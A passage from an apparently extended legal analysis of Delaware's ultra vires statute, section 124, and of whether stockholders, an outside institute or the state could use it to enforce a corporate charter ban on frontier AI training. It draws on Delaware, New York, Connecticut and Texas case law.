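In both cases the defendants raised section 124 to block a claim. Neither set of plaintiffs was seeking an injunction under section 124(1) when the judge ruled. The only known use of section 124 in Delaware's courts has therefore been as a defence.

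Two is a minimum, because the count comes from published commentary and the opinions it cites, not from a complete search of Delaware's court records. The Court of Chancery also makes some rulings orally or in short letters, as Noble did in *SEPTA*, and a case that settles early may leave no ruling. But a low number has some independent support, because Laster pointed out in *Carsanaro* that Noble had not identified any earlier case in which section 124 blocked a stockholder's direct claim of this kind.

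Section 124 probably isn't why Delaware courts rarely grant this relief. According to a treatise that Laster quotes, the old ultra vires doctrine already had "very little scope" in Delaware's case law before 1967, although no decision had clearly abolished it.

Searching for the phrase "ultra vires" would return many more cases, but the list would be misleading. Laster found that Delaware judges, including himself, had used the phrase for almost any invalid act. They had applied it to a company that advanced its directors' legal expenses without first getting the promise to repay that the statute requires, to a board that broke the terms of a stock option plan, and to waste of corporate money. Those companies had the power to pay expenses and grant options, and the complaint was about how they used that power. Laster quotes a treatise writer who was already complaining in 1908 that lawyers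 had misused the phrase until it no longer had one meaning.

Delaware judges are willing to stop invalid corporate acts on other grounds. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley* (2019), the Court of Chancery granted a preliminary injunction against the sale of 25 million shares that George Farley had issued to himself at a discount. McCarter & English's *Delaware Law Update* concludes from the case that a company must comply strictly with the statute and its by-laws. The dispute was about whether the issuance was properly authorized, since nobody doubted that a corporation has the power to issue shares.

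### Few limits to break

The simplest explanation for how rarely courts grant this relief is that most Delaware corporations have almost no limits on their power. Laster counted only three left in the statute. With some exceptions, a corporation formed after 18 April 1945 cannot award academic or honorary degrees. No corporation formed under the statute can exercise banking powers. A corporation that counts as a private foundation under federal tax law must follow certain tax rules, unless its charter opts out. An AI company could train models of any size without coming near these limits.

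The usual charter places no further limits on a company's power, because it contains the all-purpose clause that Hamermesh called "now ubiquitous". A stockholder of such a company who sued under section 124(1) would lose because they could not show that the company lacked the power to act, so a competent lawyer would advise against suing.

*SEPTA* is some evidence for this explanation. SRA's charter unusually restricted how its founder could profit from a merger, and a stockholder sued after the company announced a deal that seemed to violate that restriction. This is only one case, but it suggests that stockholders will sue over a charter limit if they have one to enforce.

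This explanation would not apply to a company with an express training ban because, unlike most companies, it would have a specific thing that it has no power to do.

### Powers that the legislature added

Delaware's legislature has also reduced the room for disputes by listing more and more corporate powers. Laster had read many ultra vires cases from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and he had the impression that the legislature added most of the powers in sections 122 and 123 in response to particular decisions that a corporation lacked them. A treatise he quotes calls section 122 "a curious mixture" that grew by historical accident.

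The legislature still works this way. After a court found an obstacle in *Moelis*, the legislature added to the list of corporate powers, even though the case was about the board's authority rather than the corporation's power. Zeberkiewicz (2024) notes that the amendment applied even to contracts that companies had made before it took effect.

Courts once doubted that a business corporation had the power to give money away without getting something in return. Section 122(9) now lets a Delaware corporation donate to the public welfare and to charitable, scientific or educational causes, which makes such gifts harder to challenge as ultra vires.

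*Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969) concerned a corporate gift of about $528,000 to a charitable foundation, partly to support a camp for underprivileged boys. Girard Henderson, who controlled the company, Alexander Dawson, had brought the gift about. A stockholder, a holding company set up by his former wife, challenged the gift and sought to make him account for the money. Vice Chancellor Marvel upheld the gift. Because the statute gave the corporation power to make donations, he asked only whether this one was reasonable. As a guide he used the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, then 5% of taxable income, and the gift was within it.

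So the stockholder's objection changed from "the company cannot give money away" to "the company gave too much". Judges rarely overrule a board on the second objection, because it concerns judgement about amounts and benefits. An AI company would want to change the objection in the same way, by treating a forbidden training run as a series of purchases that section 122 allows.

*Theodora* gives this argument limited support. The court did not base its decision on a charter ban on donations, so the argument would be much weaker at a company whose charter bans training than at one with an ordinary charter.

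### What plaintiffs stand to gain

Even a stockholder with a plausible claim about corporate power may prefer to sue for something else. The Bloodhound case shows why. The company's directors had resolved to carry out a one-for-ten reverse split and to adjust the prices at which preferred stock converted into common stock, but the charter amendment they filed left the conversion prices of three series unchanged. A preferred share in those series that converted into one common share before the split should have converted into a tenth of a share afterwards. Instead it still converted into a whole share, so its holder's claim on the company grew tenfold relative to the common stockholders' claims.

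The plaintiffs attacked the split for financial reasons. Laster expected the case to depend largely on whether managers should have received 18.87% of the sale price and whether the preferred stockholders had collected money that should have gone to the common stockholders. An injunction would have been useless by then because the sale was complete.

Courts also tolerate delay more in claims against directors. The plaintiffs sued in March 2012 over financings dating back to 2001. Laster allowed most of the old claims to continue because stockholders may rely on directors to act honestly, and he did not expect them to keep checking the company's filings with the state. A stockholder asking a court to stop a training run would not get this leeway, however good the excuse for not suing sooner.

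Lawyers' preference for money cannot be the whole explanation, because they do bring cases that seek none. The stockholder in the Goosehead case sought only declarations that certain provisions were invalid. The settlement changed some of them, and Laster awarded the lawyers $950,000 for 557 hours of work, or about $1,700 an hour. They had first asked for $3.5 million. The stockholder could receive up to $5,000 of the award. The prospect of a fee could have attracted a lawyer if a company had been about to break an obvious limit on its power in its charter.

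That fee would be harder to earn in a training case. Courts award these fees for a benefit to the corporation or its stockholders, and the company would argue that stopping a profitable run had cost them money. The stockholder could reply that all stockholders bought shares under a charter containing the ban, and that they all benefit when the company obeys it. A lawyer deciding whether to take the case could not be confident which argument would win.

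The usual plaintiffs might therefore not sue even a company whose charter bans training. But the most likely plaintiff in such a case would want to prevent the training rather than collect damages, so a later award against the directors would be a poor substitute for an injunction. An AI safety organisation, for example, could buy a share and pay its own lawyers.

Stockholders usually bring several claims together, which also keeps section 124 out of the opinions. A judge can enjoin a threatened breach of duty, so a stockholder who also accuses the directors of disloyalty might win without a ruling on corporate power.

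### Questions that lawyers settle first

Some disputes never reach a judge because lawyers examine the company's powers before it acts. Banks and other large counterparties often ask the company's lawyers for a written opinion that the company has the corporate power to make the contract. If the lawyers cannot give one, the parties change the deal or the charter.

Lawyers also often apply Delaware law to stockholder proposals in such opinions. Companies that want to leave a proposal out of their annual meeting materials send the opinions to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Laster searched the SEC's published letters for ones that mentioned the section on board authority, at least one of two leading cases on it, and at least one of three prominent Delaware law firms, and found 238. Those opinions concerned the authority of boards rather than the powers of corporations, but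 they show how often lawyers answer questions of Delaware corporate law that no court then has to decide.

A training ban might have more effect in contract negotiations than in court. A cloud provider asked to reserve billions of dollars' worth of computers would probably want a legal opinion that the customer could use them. The customer's lawyers would have to mention the ban or refuse to give the opinion. The provider would risk losing its expected profit if a court set the contract aside, so it might insist that the company repeal the ban before signing.

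The absence of lawsuits may be partly because companies checked their charters and obeyed them. Nobody can count how often this happens, because an abandoned deal leaves no judgment and often no public record.

### Greenfield's argument about illegal acts

Kent Greenfield, a law professor, argued in *Ultra Vires Lives!* (2001) that stockholders overlook a much wider use of ultra vires. According to BC Law Magazine, early in his career at Boston College he took part in an unsuccessful lawsuit against the oil company Unocal over alleged human rights violations in Burma. The experience led him to study why companies are so hard to hold responsible for what they do overseas.

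He argues from the all-purpose clause, which lets a Delaware corporation engage in any "lawful" act or activity. Because the clause covers only lawful acts, the charter does not authorise illegal ones, and they are beyond the corporation's powers. If so, a stockholder can ask a court to stop an illegal act under section 124(1), and the Attorney General can act under section 124(3). The clause would then forbid thousands of acts, even though it seems to leave almost nothing for the ultra vires doctrine to cover.

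Greenfield argued against the view, associated with the law and economics scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, that managers may, and sometimes should, break certain regulatory laws when the profit exceeds the penalty. He thought that if investors, employees and others with a stake in the company could decide in advance, they would want it to obey the law.

Sulkowski and Greenfield (2005), in *A Bridle, a Prod and a Big Stick*, compared ultra vires with class actions and shareholder proposals as ways to control corporate behaviour. The theory has a legal basis well beyond Delaware. By 2005, 47 states required charters to limit corporations to lawful activities, and 49 allowed the state to stop or dissolve a corporation that acted illegally.

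For AI companies, the theory would matter most if a government prohibited certain training runs. Suppose a law required a licence for frontier training and set a $10 million fine for training without one, and a company expected an unlicensed run to earn $500 million. On Greenfield's view, any stockholder could ask the Court of Chancery to stop the run, even if the charter didn't ban training and the regulator did nothing. A suit for damages under section 124(2) would probably fail, because the company would have made $490 million after paying the fine.

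Delaware's courts have used the same word, "lawful," differently. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey then agreed to merge with Alpha Natural Resources, and stockholders asked the Court of Chancery to stop the merger. They claimed that the directors had let managers put profit ahead of mine safety laws, and that the deal undervalued the company's legal claims against those responsible.

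In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), Vice Chancellor Leo Strine took the allegations seriously and wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Like Greenfield, he relied on the statute's requirement that corporations pursue lawful business by lawful acts. But he concluded that a director who knowingly causes a corporation to seek profit by breaking the law is disloyal to it, not that the corporation acts beyond its powers. He refused to stop Massey's merger with Alpha, partly because the claims against the directors were worth little compared with the deal and would pass to Alpha.

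In *Massey*, Strine did not directly reject Greenfield's theory. The stockholders wanted to stop a merger, not unsafe mining, so he didn't have to decide whether section 124(1) would have allowed an order against the mining. An act could be both beyond the corporation's power and a breach of the directors' duty.

But the two approaches differ greatly in practice, because a claim of disloyalty depends on what the directors knew, while a claim about corporate power depends only on whether the act is unlawful. If directors honestly believed that a training run needed no licence, they would not be disloyal under *Massey*, but on Greenfield's theory a court could still stop the run if they were wrong.

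Other evidence against Greenfield is stronger in Delaware. In *Carsanaro*, Laster quoted Henry Ballantine's advice, in his 1946 treatise on corporations, that courts should not deal with forbidden transactions "in terms of 'powers' or *ultra vires*". The model statute's commentary on illegality also counts against Greenfield, and Laster's three remaining limits on corporate power do not include a general one on unlawful acts.

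Delaware courts have also been treating other kinds of wrongdoing as a question of directors' duties rather than corporate power. Older opinions described gifts and waste of corporate assets, and acts done in bad faith or by fraud, as void. Laster concluded in *Dollens* that these statements are no longer good law. He wrote of gifts and waste, "Today, fiduciary principles police that ground." He explained that an act done in bad faith is still within the corporation's power if the corporation could have done it for a proper reason.

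Another problem with Greenfield's theory is the number of suits it would allow. If every illegal act were beyond a corporation's power, anyone with one share could ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether a factory had broken an emissions limit or a developer had copied books unlawfully to train a model. The court would have to rule on environmental, copyright and foreign law, perhaps before the regulators or courts that normally apply those laws had done so. Judges could limit such suits by refusing injunctions over minor breaches, but they would need to develop a large body of rules to do so.

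A charter ban on frontier training avoids most of these difficulties. It doesn't depend on the word "lawful", the founders chose to forbid the activity, and a judge has to interpret only one clause. A stockholder who cited Greenfield in support of such a ban might weaken the case by connecting a narrow claim to a theory that Delaware's courts have not adopted.

### New York, Connecticut and Texas

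The results of cases under similar statutes elsewhere have depended heavily on who was suing. In *711 Kings Highway* (New York, 1966), a landlord that had leased a theatre to a marine repair company lost because it was trying to escape its own contract.

That exclusion also helps explain Delaware's thin record. Parties like Pullman had strong financial reasons to argue about corporate power. Section 124 leaves the argument mainly to stockholders, who usually have less at stake in any one contract, and to public officials with many other duties. A training ban would not change who can make the argument.

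The member who sued the lunch club in *Cross v. Midtown Club* (Connecticut, 1976) was in a much better position, and he won. The directors had refused to seat a woman he brought to lunch and had rejected a woman he proposed for membership. According to the opinion reprinted by Lumen Learning, neither the club's certificate nor its by-laws set qualifications for membership or restricted members' lunch guests.

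*Cross* is the most encouraging of these cases for a stockholder trying to enforce a ban on training. An insider sued over a continuing practice, and the judge compared that practice with the club's short statement of purpose. An express ban would be easier to apply, because the judge in *Cross* had to infer from that statement what the club could not do.

The remedy also cost the club unusually little, however, because it could comply by admitting women, without breaking a large contract or abandoning an investment. A judge asked to halt a training run would have to consider the cost of idle computers and the claims of suppliers. The Oregon judges who refused to cancel the Westover guarantee were likewise dealing with a completed bargain and an unpaid creditor.

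A recent Texas case concerned a charter that gave control to an outside body. Southern Methodist University (SMU) began in 1911 as a corporation that Methodist conferences were to own, control and manage. Halliburton, in *Third-Party Beneficiary Rights Under Texas Nonprofit Corporation Charter*, explains that from 1916 the charter forbade any amendment without the church's approval. The 1996 version gave this right of approval to the South Central Jurisdictional Conference of the United Methodist Church. In 2019, during a dispute over doctrine in the church, SMU's trustees voted 34 to 1 to delete every reference to the Conference from the charter, and they did not get the Conference's approval.

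The Conference sued, arguing that the trustees' amendments were ultra vires and void. SMU replied that the Texas statute allows only shareholders or members, the corporation itself and the attorney general to raise that objection. SMU had no shareholders or members, so on its reading only the university or the attorney general could have raised it.

The trial court dismissed the case, but the court of appeals revived most of it. The appeals court agreed that the Conference could not attack the amendments solely for being ultra vires, but held that it could attack them if they also breached another legal duty, such as a contractual one. Noble had drawn a similar line in Delaware when he let the claim against SRA's directors continue.

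In June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court also ruled for the Conference. A separate section of Texas law lets a religious body control the board of an educational nonprofit, and the court held that the general ultra vires section could not take away the Conference's authority to enforce that control. The court also held that the Conference could sue for breach of contract, because it regarded the charter as a contract between SMU and the state that expressly gave the Conference rights as a third party. The ruling only rejected SMU's attempt to get the case dismissed early, so it did not finally decide whether the amendments were valid.

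The Conference thus succeeded while mostly avoiding the ultra vires statute, which is another reason to be careful about counting cases. A dispute that looks like a textbook example of a corporation exceeding its charter can end in a ruling on contract law, and a search for successful ultra vires suits would miss it.

The case is relevant to training bans that give an outside research institute a veto over repeal. If the company deleted the ban without asking, the institute would be in much the same position as the Conference and could argue that the charter named it and gave it a specific right. People whom the ban was meant to protect could not rely on the same reasoning, because the Texas justices made clear that an intent to benefit individual Methodists in SMU's charter did not by itself give them a right to sue.

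A Delaware court might not follow the Texas decision, however. The Texas justices relied on a statute about religious bodies and educational nonprofits, which would not help an institute with a veto at a for-profit AI company. Delaware judges usually describe a charter as a contract between the corporation and its stockholders, so the institute would have to persuade them that an outsider can enforce it. An institute that held its veto through a share could avoid that problem by suing as a stockholder.
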